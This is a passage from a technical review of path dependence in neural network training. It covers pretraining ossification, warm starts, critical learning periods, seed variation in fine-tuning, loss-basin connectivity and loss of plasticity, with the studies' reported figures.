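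Measuring the harm in units of data can make it look larger than it is. When a model is near the lowest loss it can reach, more data hardly changes its loss, so a tiny deficit in loss corresponds to a huge deficit in data. According to the paper's appendix, this makes the conversion unreliable near that limit. The small pretrained models did have a higher loss, but "a hundred times the data" describes how persistent the gap was rather than its size.

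### Repeated text as a possible cause

Large text collections contain many duplicates, and Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, tested whether training on them could cause ossification. They use rough numbers to explain why repetition might do damage. A model with 800 million weights has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and one with half as many weights about 2.2. If a tenth of the larger model's training tokens are repeats, and it memorises them perfectly but becomes as bad as the smaller model on everything else, its average loss is 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98, below the original 2.0. Training therefore favours memorisation even when it halves the model's effective size. The damage is greatest at intermediate rates of repetition, where the repeated text is small enough to memorise but large enough to take up much of the network.

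They then fine-tuned damaged models on Python and compared them with models trained from scratch. A large ossification effect appeared only under extreme conditions, with 90% of the pretraining tokens repeated at the most harmful rate. That cut the base model's effective size by a factor of 73. After fine-tuning, the remaining loss was a factor of 1.6, meaning that the model did only as well as one trained from scratch with 1.6 times fewer weights. (The results section ties the 1.6 to a milder case, with 50% repetition and a tenfold cut, but the discussion gives 90%, as does the caption of the relevant figure.)

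The experiment shows that bad pretraining can leave a deficit that fine-tuning doesn't fully repair. But no developer would knowingly pretrain a model this way, and fine-tuning still undid most of the damage. The fine-tuning runs used half the pretraining learning rate and otherwise nearly the same settings, so the comparison doesn't show whether better settings would have repaired more. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues call their result "medium causal evidence" that repetition contributes to ossification.

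### Warm starts on the same kind of data

Pretraining can hurt performance even when the new data are of the same kind as the old. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained image classifiers on a random half of a dataset until they converged, then continued training them on the whole dataset. They compared these "warm-started" networks with others trained on the whole dataset from random weights.

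| Network and optimiser | Dataset | Accuracy from scratch (%) | Accuracy after warm start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain gradient descent | CIFAR-10 | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-18, Adam | CIFAR-10 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| ResNet-18, Adam | CIFAR-100 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| ResNet-18, Adam | SVHN | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| Logistic regression, Adam | CIFAR-10 | 33.8 | 33.3 |

The pretrained ResNets and those trained from scratch fitted their CIFAR-10 training images equally well, so the deficit here looks like inductive bias. Logistic regression, whose loss is convex, showed almost no deficit. A few passes through the first half of the data were enough to harm a ResNet, and standard regularisation methods did not remove the harm.

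Ash and Adams also tested whether different training settings would help, trying every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates. Some warm-started networks matched those trained from scratch, but they took just as long to train. Their final weights also had little correlation with their starting weights, so they had closed the gap by losing most of what they learned in the first stage. The experiments used no learning-rate schedules or data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images), which made the classifiers weak by usual standards. The size of the gap may therefore be different with a modern training recipe.

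The remedy that Ash and Adams propose, "shrink and perturb", changes the weights once before the new training begins:

θ ← λθ + noise, with λ between 0 and 1

In a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms, this shrinking multiplies all the output scores by λ^L. The ranking of the classes stays the same, but the network becomes less confident. Suppose a three-layer network gives two classes scores of 5 and 1, so the first class has a probability of 98%. With λ = 0.6, the scores fall to 1.08 and 0.216, and the probability falls to 70%. The loss on old images rises, so their gradients become sizeable again. In an ordinary warm start, new images produce much larger gradients than old ones, and Ash and Adams think this imbalance causes the harm.

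When CIFAR-10 images were added 1,000 at a time, a λ of 0.6 with a little noise matched the accuracy of retraining from scratch after each addition, in much less time. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) later applied the method to a fixed dataset with similar settings, using a λ of 0.4 and adding a freshly initialised network's weights multiplied by 0.1.

Ash and Adams repeated the comparison with different datasets in the two stages, as in ordinary transfer learning. Pretraining often helped when the second dataset was small and hurt when it was large. For some pairs of dissimilar datasets, it hurt at every size. Networks that started from shrunken pretrained weights always did at least as well as the better of ordinary pretraining and training from scratch. Shrinking the weights largely keeps the features learned in pretraining, so if it removes a deficit, those features were probably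 not the main problem.

### ImageNet and object detection

For years, most systems that locate objects in photographs started from a network pretrained to classify images from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) questioned whether this was necessary. They trained detectors on COCO, a dataset of about 118,000 photographs with the objects marked, and scored them by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100.

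"Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training" found that the benefit of pretraining an object detector depended on how long it was then trained on COCO. After 180,000 steps, a ResNet-50 detector reached 40.3 AP with pretraining and 36.8 without. After 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.1 and 41.3. The paper then repeated the comparison with fewer COCO images, using hyperparameters chosen for the pretrained detector in both cases.

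| COCO training images | AP with pretraining | AP from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

With 1,000 images, the detector trained from scratch fitted its training data as well as the pretrained one but did much worse on new images. A separate hyperparameter search raised its score only to 5.4. The advantage of pretraining disappeared between 3,500 and 10,000 images. Other factors besides the number of images also matter, because training from scratch fell short on PASCAL VOC too, which has 15,000 images but fewer objects in each.

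Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, found that pretraining can lower a detector's accuracy on COCO. They trained each detector until more training stopped helping, and varied the strength of the data augmentation. Pretraining raised AP by 0.3 with the weakest augmentation but lowered it by 1.0 with the strongest, from 44.3 to 43.3. With a fifth of the COCO images and strong augmentation, pretraining raised AP by 2.6.

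They also used the ImageNet pictures for self-training, in which a detector trained on COCO labelled the pictures and a new detector then trained on both collections. This raised the score by 1.3 AP in the setting where pretraining lowered it by 1.0. The pictures were therefore useful for detection, and the harm came from using them with their original labels to set the starting weights. Training a network to classify whole pictures does little to make it represent exactly where objects are. Consistent with this, Kaiming He and colleagues found that training from scratch had its clearest advantage, about 1 AP, on a measure that requires precise location.

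The deficit of 1 AP is small, and part of it could come from the learning rate. Zoph and colleagues used 0.32 for both pretrained and random weights, which may have suited the random weights better. Starting from a stronger ImageNet model also halved the deficit to 0.5 AP.

### Newer comparisons

In most comparisons from 2025 and 2026, the pretrained model is still ahead at the largest dataset tested. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that continuing to train a mainly English model on Portuguese gave better results than training from scratch on twice as many Portuguese tokens. In *Scaling subjects in cross-modal alignment* (2026), a study of models that match brain recordings to videos, the pretrained model's lead grew with the data. Each doubling of the number of people recorded helped the pretrained model 1.5 to 1.7 times as much as it helped models trained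 from scratch.

The advantage of pretraining also seems to grow with scale. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) compared twelve sizes of particle-physics model over 300 training runs. Pretraining on data that included hypothetical new particles lowered the loss at every size, and by more in larger models. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) instead varied the length of pretraining, using checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, an open language model. The checkpoint taken after 210 billion tokens reached stage 24 of a reasoning curriculum with about a ninth of the compute needed by the checkpoint taken after 2.1 billion. Even the earlier checkpoint learned much faster than a randomly initialised network. These results concern learning speed, so they don't rule out worse final performance, but they give no sign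 that the weights had become too rigid to learn.

None of this directly contradicts the reversal, which appeared only when there was far more data than the model could use. *Cross-functional transferability in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) estimates where a reversal might occur for models that predict the energies of atoms and the forces on them. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on 1,000 new data points worked better than training from scratch on 10,000. If both trends continued as straight lines, training from scratch would catch up at about 720,000 points for energy and 317,000 for forces. However, any two lines with different slopes meet somewhere, and the experiment did not use enough data to test these estimates.

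Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, give the strongest recent evidence that pretraining reduces the value of later data. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion weights in two stages, with over 450 runs. In some runs, the second stage moved the model to code or mathematics. In others, it continued on the same kind of text after enlarging the model, a technique called model growth. They fitted the final loss with

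L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ ln D₁) + E

where D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of tokens in the two stages, E is the loss that no amount of data can remove, and the other constants are positive. A longer first stage lowers the loss at the start of the second, but it also makes each further increase in D₂ less useful.

According to the formula, ln(L − E) changes by −α₁ + α₃ ln D₂ for each unit increase in ln D₁. This change is negative while D₂ is below e^(α₁/α₃) and positive above it, so once D₂ passes that value, a longer first stage should make the final model worse, much as in catastrophic overtraining. Liew and Kato looked for this crossover by training a small enlarged model on up to about 2,000 tokens per weight, but random variation between runs hid any effect. They did not find it in a model enlarged from 0.5 to 1 billion weights either.

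A model with 1 billion weights trained from scratch did eventually overtake the enlarged one. That comparison involves no change of domain, so it is closer to a warm start than to the move from text to Python. The second stage also reused the first stage's learning-rate settings unless otherwise noted. Models pretrained for longer had larger gradients in the second stage, and the reused settings may have suited them less well.

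Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, tuned their models more carefully. In small regression networks, they searched for good hyperparameters separately for each starting point. For language models of up to 1.2 billion weights, they adjusted the hyperparameters by a rule that accounts for width. They grew models using a version of shrink and perturb. Doubling model size gave the most reliable speed-up, mostly at budgets under 20 tokens per weight, and the gain faded as the budget grew. Beyond a certain growth factor, starting from the smaller model had no advantage. Better tuning therefore does not preserve the benefit of an old checkpoint indefinitely, at least when the model grows.

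The loss of benefit may not be universal. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied further training that teaches a model to handle longer inputs. An additive law fitted the results across five model sizes and more than a hundred combinations of budgets. In such a law, each stage contributes its own term, so a longer first stage does not reduce the second stage's contribution. But when Liew and Kato tried an additive law on their code runs, its error was about two and a half times that of the formula above. The results may differ because longer inputs are a smaller change than a new kind of text.

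Learning rates affect such curves. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) found that predicting the loss during a second stage required accounting for both the shift in the data and the decay of the learning rate. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) found that a low rate, such as 0.0001, converged better than more aggressive schedules. But none of these newer studies repeats the text-to-Python experiment with a separate search for each starting point. The 2021 reversal was found in small models with borrowed settings, and it has been neither confirmed at scale nor refuted.

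### What a from-scratch baseline can show

If a pretrained model does worse than one trained from scratch in a fair comparison, pretraining hurt performance on that task, but a tie is harder to interpret. The warm-started networks that matched training from scratch in Ash and Adams's search had moved far from their starting weights. The COCO detectors' tied scores don't show whether they also moved far or kept ImageNet features that neither helped nor hurt.

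Pretraining can do some harm even when the pretrained model clearly outperforms one trained from scratch. Shorter pretraining, different data or shrunken weights might have worked better. With a fifth of the COCO images, for example, pretraining on ImageNet raised AP by 2.6 over training from scratch, but self-training on the same ImageNet images raised it by 3.4.

A model trained from scratch is an almost useless baseline for the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant. Even a million sample answers could not teach a randomly initialised network what a base model learns from trillions of tokens. The pretrained model would perform much better even if pretraining had firmly fixed some of its behaviour. Researchers who want to know whether pretraining has gone on too long therefore have to compare base models with each other.

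## Changing the order of the data or the random seed

A fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch differ in how much training they have had as well as in their history. A stricter test of path dependence keeps the data and the task the same and changes only the order of the examples or the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, such as its initial weights. Some of these changes alter a network permanently, while others make almost no difference. The result also depends on whether researchers compare the networks' scores on familiar examples, their behaviour on unusual ones or their internal workings.

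### Blurred images early in training

A kitten that has one eye covered early in life can permanently lose vision in that eye. Biologists call this vulnerable stage a critical period. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same effect in image classifiers. They shrank CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged them again to remove the fine detail. The network trained first on these blurred images, then on the sharp originals for 160 epochs (passes through the dataset). A control network trained only on the sharp images, also for 160 epochs. When the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network made far more errors than the control after training, up to about three times as many.

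The blurred network had more training in total, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of order. A second experiment came closer by limiting the blur to 40 epochs and varying when it began. Blur did the most damage at around epoch 30, while the network was still improving rapidly, and later blur had little or no effect.

The falling learning rate can't be the only cause of the damage, because the effect also appeared at a constant rate, though over a longer period, and with the Adam optimiser. The effect was larger in deeper networks. Since the rate fell by 3% per epoch, a network that saw sharp images late may still have been taking steps too small to recover. A higher rate after the blur might have helped, so 160 epochs of training are not enough to support the claim that no amount of further training can repair the damage.

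Recovery also depended on the kind of corruption. Networks first trained on upside-down images or shuffled labels recovered fully. Pure noise did lasting harm, but less than blur did. According to Achille and colleagues, blur does more harm because the network learns from blurred photographs that fine detail does not exist, whereas noise contains no information about photographs.

To see what had changed inside, they measured how strongly the network's predictions depend on its weights. The measure is the trace of the Fisher information matrix F:

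tr(F) = E‖∇ log p(y|x)‖²

Here p(y|x) is the probability the network gives to label y for image x, the gradient is with respect to the weights, and E is the average over the images and over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. In normal training this quantity rose steeply and then fell, peaking at about the epochs when blur did the most damage. By this measure, applied to each layer, a normal network relied mostly on its middle layers, while one trained on blurred images for 100 epochs relied more on the top layers, even after the images became sharp. If the blur ended earlier, the network could partly shift back to the middle layers.

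Achille and colleagues suggest that early training carries the network through a narrow, steep region of the loss into a wide valley that it can't later leave. The measurements are consistent with this explanation, but they are only correlational.

### Competition in linear networks

Frozen units or vanishing gradients could have caused the damage in those classifiers, but critical periods can occur without either. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) found them in linear networks, which have neither problem. One of their networks adds the outputs of two parallel pathways, A and B, like signals from two eyes. When they stopped B from learning for the first 150 epochs, A learned every feature and B learned none, even after the block ended. A block of the same length in the middle of training affected only the features that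 the network had not yet learned, and a late block changed almost nothing.

The equations show why an early lead can become permanent. If the layers of a pathway share its strength equally, its strength K on one feature grows at a rate proportional to

K^(2 − 2/D) · (S − K_A − K_B)

where D is the number of layers and S is the total strength that the feature needs. Growth stops when the two pathways together reach S, whichever of them supplied it. Suppose S is 1 and the block ends when A has reached 0.1 and B is still at 0.01.

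| Layers in each pathway | Share of the feature that A ends up with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5% |
| 2 | 90.9% |
| 3 | 97.7% |
| 4 | 98.4% |

With one layer, both pathways grow at the same speed, and B nearly catches up. With two layers, their ratio stays at ten to one. With more layers, the stronger pathway grows faster relative to its size, so the ratio increases. But the complete network computes the same function in every case, so testing its outputs would reveal no path dependence.

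In a second experiment, early training also affected the outputs. A network had to fill in a 100 × 100 table after seeing 2,000 of its 10,000 entries. The table had a simple structure, with only five channels of the kind described for the two-layer network of Springer and colleagues. A three-layer network trained on it from scratch filled the gaps almost perfectly. Networks first trained for a long time on a table with ten channels did worse, because they kept the extra channels and used them to fit the known entries. Pretraining on a table with two or five channels did no harm.

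The harm disappeared when the network was trained on 3,000 or 4,000 entries. Extra data also removed the effect of pretraining in the diagonal network, but only when the data left one possible answer. Here, infinitely many tables fit even 4,000 entries, and training still produced one with exactly five channels. In practice, new data may overcome a bad starting point well before they rule out all other solutions.

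*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) distinguishes the two-pathway effect from a general loss of the ability to train. In the two-pathway effect, the whole network still learns because one pathway compensates for a defect that the experimenters created in the other.

### Pretraining curricula

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the order of the pretraining data affects how well fine-tuning can suppress one behaviour without disturbing another. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of five-letter strings. Each sequence gives four strings with their answers, then a fifth without one. The answer is either the first letter of every string in the sequence or the last letter of every string, and the network must infer which rule applies from the four examples. If the examples include "kqzbn: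 k" and "fhdsi: f", the answer to "jaegm" is "j".

A balanced curriculum mixed the two rules equally throughout. An imbalanced one began with 90% of the sequences using the last letter and moved gradually to an equal mix. When tested on new strings, all 100 networks trained with the imbalanced curriculum had learned both rules, compared with 22 of the 100 trained with the balanced one. Most of the others had learned to choose one of the two end letters but not how to tell which one was correct.

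Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned the successful networks to refuse one task and continue doing the other. The permitted task made up 10% of the fine-tuning examples. The balanced networks began refusing both tasks, and their accuracy on the permitted one dropped before it recovered. The imbalanced networks hardly refused the permitted task.

The reason seems to be that the balanced networks used the same circuit for both rules. Replacing the output of the second attention layer with its average value cut their accuracy to 52% on the first-letter task and 43% on the last-letter task. In the imbalanced networks, the same change reduced first-letter accuracy to 2% but left last-letter accuracy at 99%.

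This experiment doesn't isolate order, because the imbalanced curriculum also contains a different mix of examples. About two thirds of the curriculum's sequences use the last letter, according to the schedule in the paper's appendix. A constant 85:15 mix also produced networks that learned both rules and rarely refused the wrong task, though they took longer to learn. The result may depend on the network learning one rule before the other, whether or not the data change over time.

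A second experiment by Bruijns and colleagues did give both groups of networks the same total amount of each kind of data. They invented a language of short personal profiles with rules such as "anyone named Alice is a builder", and pretrained four-layer transformers on a mixture of profiles that obeyed the rules and profiles that broke them. In one group, 40% of the examples broke a rule throughout pretraining. In the other, the share rose from 5% to 80%, averaging 40%. They then fine-tuned all the networks for 200 epochs on profiles that obeyed the rules.

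When the networks wrote profiles freely, both groups almost never broke a rule. On prompts designed to trigger a particular rule, the networks that had seen mostly correct profiles early in pretraining were less likely to break it. They did about as well as networks for which only 5% of pretraining examples had broken a rule. Networks trained on the reverse schedule, in which the share of rule-breaking examples fell from 80% to 5%, did as poorly as those trained with a constant 80%. The more reliable networks had seen the most rule-breaking just before fine-tuning, so the result is hard to explain by recent examples having the most influence.

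These networks are tiny, and the language experiment repeated the same 1,200 profiles for hundreds of epochs. Larger models show a related effect. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* reports that, in language models with 135 million and 1 billion weights, performance right after learning a target ability did not reliably predict how much of that ability would survive further fine-tuning on something else.

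### One base model, a hundred fine-tunings

In most fine-tuning, the developer takes the base model as given, and only the seed varies. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Every run began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

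On new MNLI examples, the 100 models' accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed on 93% of the labels on average. McCoy and colleagues also tested them on HANS, a set of sentences designed to expose shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will label the second sentence as implied. On sentences with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

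Even on HANS, performance was reasonably consistent in five of the six main categories. It varied dramatically only in the category that required the models to reject pairs with shared words. MNLI apparently does too little to rule out the shortcut, so chance events in fine-tuning partly determine how far each model relies on it.

On ordinary examples, some of the apparent variation between seeds is measurement error. A model may score well because the test happened to contain examples that suited it. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this error from real differences between the models by fine-tuning BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases.

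| Model | Standard deviation of test error | Estimate for an unlimited test set | Share of the variance that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points | About 7% |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points | About 86% |

Choosing the best 15% of BERT-base runs on one set of examples improved accuracy on another by only 0.09 points. The seed made almost no real difference to this model's ordinary performance, while most of the variation in BERT-large was real. Low path dependence in one model therefore doesn't guarantee low path dependence in a larger one, even in the same family.

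### The straight line between two models

Scores don't reveal whether two fine-tuned models are variations on one solution or different solutions. Linear mode connectivity offers a test. Researchers take the weights of two trained models, θ_A and θ_B, and measure the loss L at points on the straight line between them. The height of the barrier is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)]

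If this is close to zero, the models are linearly connected, and researchers usually say they lie in the same loss basin.

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them. Suppose a network has weights w and v and a single coefficient β = wv, the right coefficient is 1, and the loss is ½(β − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give β = 1 and a loss of zero, but the point halfway between them is (0, 0), where the loss is ½. A barrier alone therefore does not prove that two models behave differently.

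Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, applied the test to image classifiers. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet to recognise chest diseases in X-rays and objects in photographs, clip art and quick sketches. Two runs from the pretrained weights had no barrier between them, while two runs from random weights did, even when both started from the same ones. The fine-tuned runs also made similar mistakes, and their weights stayed closer together. On photographs, the distance was about 193, compared with 815 for the two runs from scratch.

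On this evidence, pretraining makes the result of fine-tuning much less dependent on the seed, because it starts every run in the same basin. BERT runs, however, can end up in different basins. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) tested the BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI. The models that did well on the word-overlap part of HANS were linearly connected to one another, as were the ones that did badly, but barriers separated the two groups. These barriers appeared in the loss on ordinary MNLI examples, on which all the models had similar accuracy.

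*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes grouping the models by HANS score as essentially equivalent to grouping them by connectivity. But in the original results, group membership explained only some of the variation in HANS scores, and models near the edge of the better group behaved a little more like those in the other group.

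Juneja and colleagues found similar groups in models that detect duplicate questions, and followed them through training. Models near the boundary between the two groups sometimes drifted towards the larger one, which generalised better. Models in the middle of either group moved further from the other as training went on, so longer fine-tuning would not have helped those in the smaller group generalise better. It might be possible to identify those runs early and stop them.

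### One basin, different behaviour

Even if every run ends in the same basin, the resulting models can disagree on unusual inputs. A basin is defined by the loss on a particular set of examples, and that loss may not depend on everything the network does.

Suppose a linear classifier has one coefficient for shape and another for colour. If the two features are always equal in the fine-tuning data, as with the red triangles and blue squares, the classifier's output on this data depends only on the sum of the coefficients. If the right sum is 1, then (1, 0), (0, 1) and every point on the line between them have zero loss, so there is no barrier. But on an input where the shape feature is 1 and the colour feature is 0, the classifier with coefficients (1, 0) outputs 1 and the one with (0, 1) outputs 0.

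Pretraining can fix the basin in this way by determining which features are available and easy to use, while the seed affects where in the basin a run stops. Once the loss is flat, gradient descent doesn't bring the runs together. The BERT results are weak evidence of this too. Averaging the weights of two models from the group that relied on shared words gave a loss on HANS well below that of either model, so the basin contained better solutions that fine-tuning had not reached.

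Agreement between fine-tuning runs is weak evidence that pretraining doesn't constrain fine-tuning, because the runs may all have inherited the same bias from one base model. To find out how much the base model itself depends on chance, researchers need to repeat the pretraining.

### Repeated pretraining and convergence

Pretraining a language model many times is expensive, so the evidence comes mostly from small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal et al., 2025) added nine new seeds at each of five sizes of the open Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed changed both the initial weights and the order of the training data. Apart from some outlier runs, the models developed very similar internal representations and performed similarly on language tasks throughout training. This is good evidence that the main course of pretraining doesn't depend on the seed, at least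 at these sizes. But these tests may have missed some differences, since the BERT models also looked interchangeable until McCoy and colleagues tested them on sentences chosen to tell them apart.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola (2024) argue that networks with different designs and training data, including networks trained on images and on text, are converging on a shared representation of the world. They compare two networks by listing each input's nearest neighbours in both and measuring the overlap, so an input with three of ten neighbours in common scores 0.3. More capable models tended to score higher, but the agreement between image and text models remained far from complete. Some similarity measures also rise simply because networks are larger, so the comparison needs a baseline of unrelated representations. Two models can agree on which inputs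 are alike and still use that information differently.

*Same features, different encodings*, by Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton, compares two ways a network can reach the same solution. In grokking, the network fits its training examples early and begins to generalise only after a long delay, whereas in steady learning both happen together. The physicists induced both in networks that classified the phases of a simulated magnet, performed modular addition or recognised handwritten digits. The networks learned the same features either way. In the magnet task, for instance, they learned to calculate the energy of each snapshot.

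The networks could differ by as much as a factor of ten in how efficiently they encoded those features. Manning-Coe and colleagues therefore found low path dependence in what the networks learned but considerable path dependence in how they stored it. An inefficient encoding may leave less of the network free for new features during later fine-tuning, but they did not test this.

### The 2022 debate

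The post that opened the 2022 debate on an AI alignment forum described two extremes. If path dependence is high, features learned early persist and influence which features the model learns next. A test halfway through training is then a good guide to the finished model, and a small early intervention can have a large effect. If path dependence is low, the finished model depends mainly on the data and on the kinds of solutions the learner tends to find. Later training can then undo whatever a test found halfway through, but two laboratories using slightly different methods should get similar models.

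The post mostly left open which picture is right. It listed several properties that could vary separately, including how much models differ between seeds, whether they form distinct groups and whether early circuits survive, but its guess was that these properties tend to rise and fall together.

The replies disagreed. One commenter was ready to bet that most current designs have almost no path dependence, because experiments replicate so well. Another cited the ossification results of Hernandez and colleagues as evidence that path dependence is high. A third noted that induction heads, circuits that continue a repeated pattern in text, form at about the same point of training in models of many sizes. According to another reply, one answer is unlikely to hold for all training methods, and low path dependence is very hard to prove because it requires showing that two models are equivalent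 on practically all inputs.

The experiments support this last view. They are also evidence against the guess that the properties occur together. The BERT models were consistent on ordinary sentences but not on HANS. The two-pathway networks computed identical functions with different internal structures, and the networks trained on invented profiles wrote equally correct profiles but responded differently to targeted prompts.

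A later forum post conjectured that fine-tuning depends on the seed when pretraining stops far from convergence. The base model would then have many similarly useful features, and different fine-tuning runs would use different combinations of them. With more pretraining, one combination would become clearly more useful than the others, and every run would use it. As evidence, the post noted that averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models works better for heavily pretrained base models, such as T5 and RoBERTa, than for BERT. Large language models are usually trained on their data only once, so the post predicted that their fine-tuning would depend on the seed.

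The comparison is suggestive, but those models also differ in design and data, so the amount of pretraining may not be the cause. The argument also relies on models in the same basin using the same mechanism, and the shape and colour example shows that they need not. A reply added that the learning rate matters. With small steps, a heavily pretrained model may never leave its basin, but a large enough rate can push any model out, though the model then loses much of what it learned. A direct test would be to fine-tune models with several seeds from early and late checkpoints of one pretraining run, then compare them on examples like those in HANS.

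## Loss of learning ability in very long training

Fine-tuning from early and late checkpoints can also show whether a network becomes worse at learning as training goes on. Psychologists noticed this loss of plasticity in small networks around 2000, and recent experiments have found it in modern ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, then a new pair, and so on for thousands of pairs. On early pairs it reached up to 88% accuracy. By the 2,000th pair it was at best slightly better than a linear network, and at some learning rates worse.

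Lyle and colleagues had studied such a decline in reinforcement-learning agents trained on simple image tasks. They paused training at intervals and trained a copy of each network on new random targets. Copies of early checkpoints quickly reached a low loss. In the example they show, the later the checkpoint, the more slowly its copy improved, but the copies didn't level off early at a high loss, as they would have if training had trapped them in a poor solution.

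In both studies the task or its targets kept changing, whereas a language model usually trains on one large mixture of text. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on language models and also tried to predict when the decline begins.

### Eight languages in rotation

The models trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then started again with English. One cycle was therefore 40 billion tokens, and the longest runs lasted 48 cycles, or about 1.9 trillion tokens. The eight models had 5 million to 314 million parameters outside the embedding layers. They had nearly the same proportions, so they differed mainly in size.

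After each cycle, the researchers copied the model and trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which never appeared in the main run. They chose Vietnamese because it is unrelated to the other eight languages, so the models would have to learn something new. They measured the copy's loss on held-out Vietnamese text every 95 steps, then discarded the copy. They reset the optimiser's running averages at the start of every task, so stale averages can't explain the results.

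For cycle k, the reported change in the area under this loss curve (AUC) is

100 × (AUC_k / AUC₁ − 1)

so a positive value means that the model learned Vietnamese less efficiently than it had after the first cycle.

The area eventually began to rise in every model. The two smallest models got worse from the first cycle, while larger models improved for some time first. The area fell by 0.5% in the 53-million model and by more than 1.5% in the 314-million model before it started rising.

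These changes and the decline are both small, and the last language before the test could matter as much. In the 12-million model, the area was 2.82 after English and 2.87 after Japanese, a 2% difference. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues report that such differences often hid the loss of plasticity, so to locate the turning points they tested only after Chinese, German and Russian, which help with Vietnamese to a similar degree, and smoothed the results.

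The onset is the turning point at which a model learns best, and a model past it can still learn well. The 27-million-parameter model reached its onset after 80 billion tokens, but took until 320 billion to become as slow at learning Vietnamese as it had been after the first cycle.

### Training without abrupt changes

Switching languages every 5 billion tokens is unlike normal pretraining, and abrupt changes are known to worsen the loss of learning ability. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on random labels and repeatedly replaced some of the labels with new ones. Replacing 1% at a time hardly affected later learning, while replacing larger shares did more damage for the same total number of replacements.

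Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues therefore trained their models with 5, 12 and 27 million parameters on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and tested how well they learned Vietnamese after every 5 billion tokens. All three eventually got worse at learning it, the smallest sooner than the largest. The 27-million model's ability fell back to its initial level after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the initial level was measured after 5 billion tokens with the constant mixture and after 40 billion with alternating languages.

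This is the result that matters most for ordinary pretraining, because it shows that models can lose learning ability even when the task doesn't change. But it covers only the three smallest models, so we can't infer from it how a constant mixture would affect when a large model starts to lose that ability.

### The onset law

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a power law to the eight turning points:

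T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

Here P is the number of parameters outside the embedding layers, and T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the onset.

| Parameters (millions) | Observed onset (tasks) | Onset according to the law (tasks) | Observed onset (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| 12 | 6 | 9 | 30 |
| 27 | 16 | 19 | 80 |
| 39 | 18 | 25 | 90 |
| 53 | 54 | 32 | 270 |
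| 83 | 54 | 46 | 270 |
| 106 | 62 | 56 | 310 |
| 314 | 118 | 138 | 590 |

The law fits reasonably well but unevenly. The 53-million-parameter model lasted 1.7 times as long as predicted, while the 12-million-parameter model lasted only two thirds of the predicted time.

Because the exponent is below 1, ten times as many parameters delay the onset by a factor of only 6.7. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that increasing model size has diminishing returns for preserving plasticity. Their data don't firmly establish this, because the exponent has a standard error of 0.10 and, with only eight models, a 95% confidence interval from about 0.58 to 1.08. That interval includes 1, at which the onset would grow in proportion to model size.

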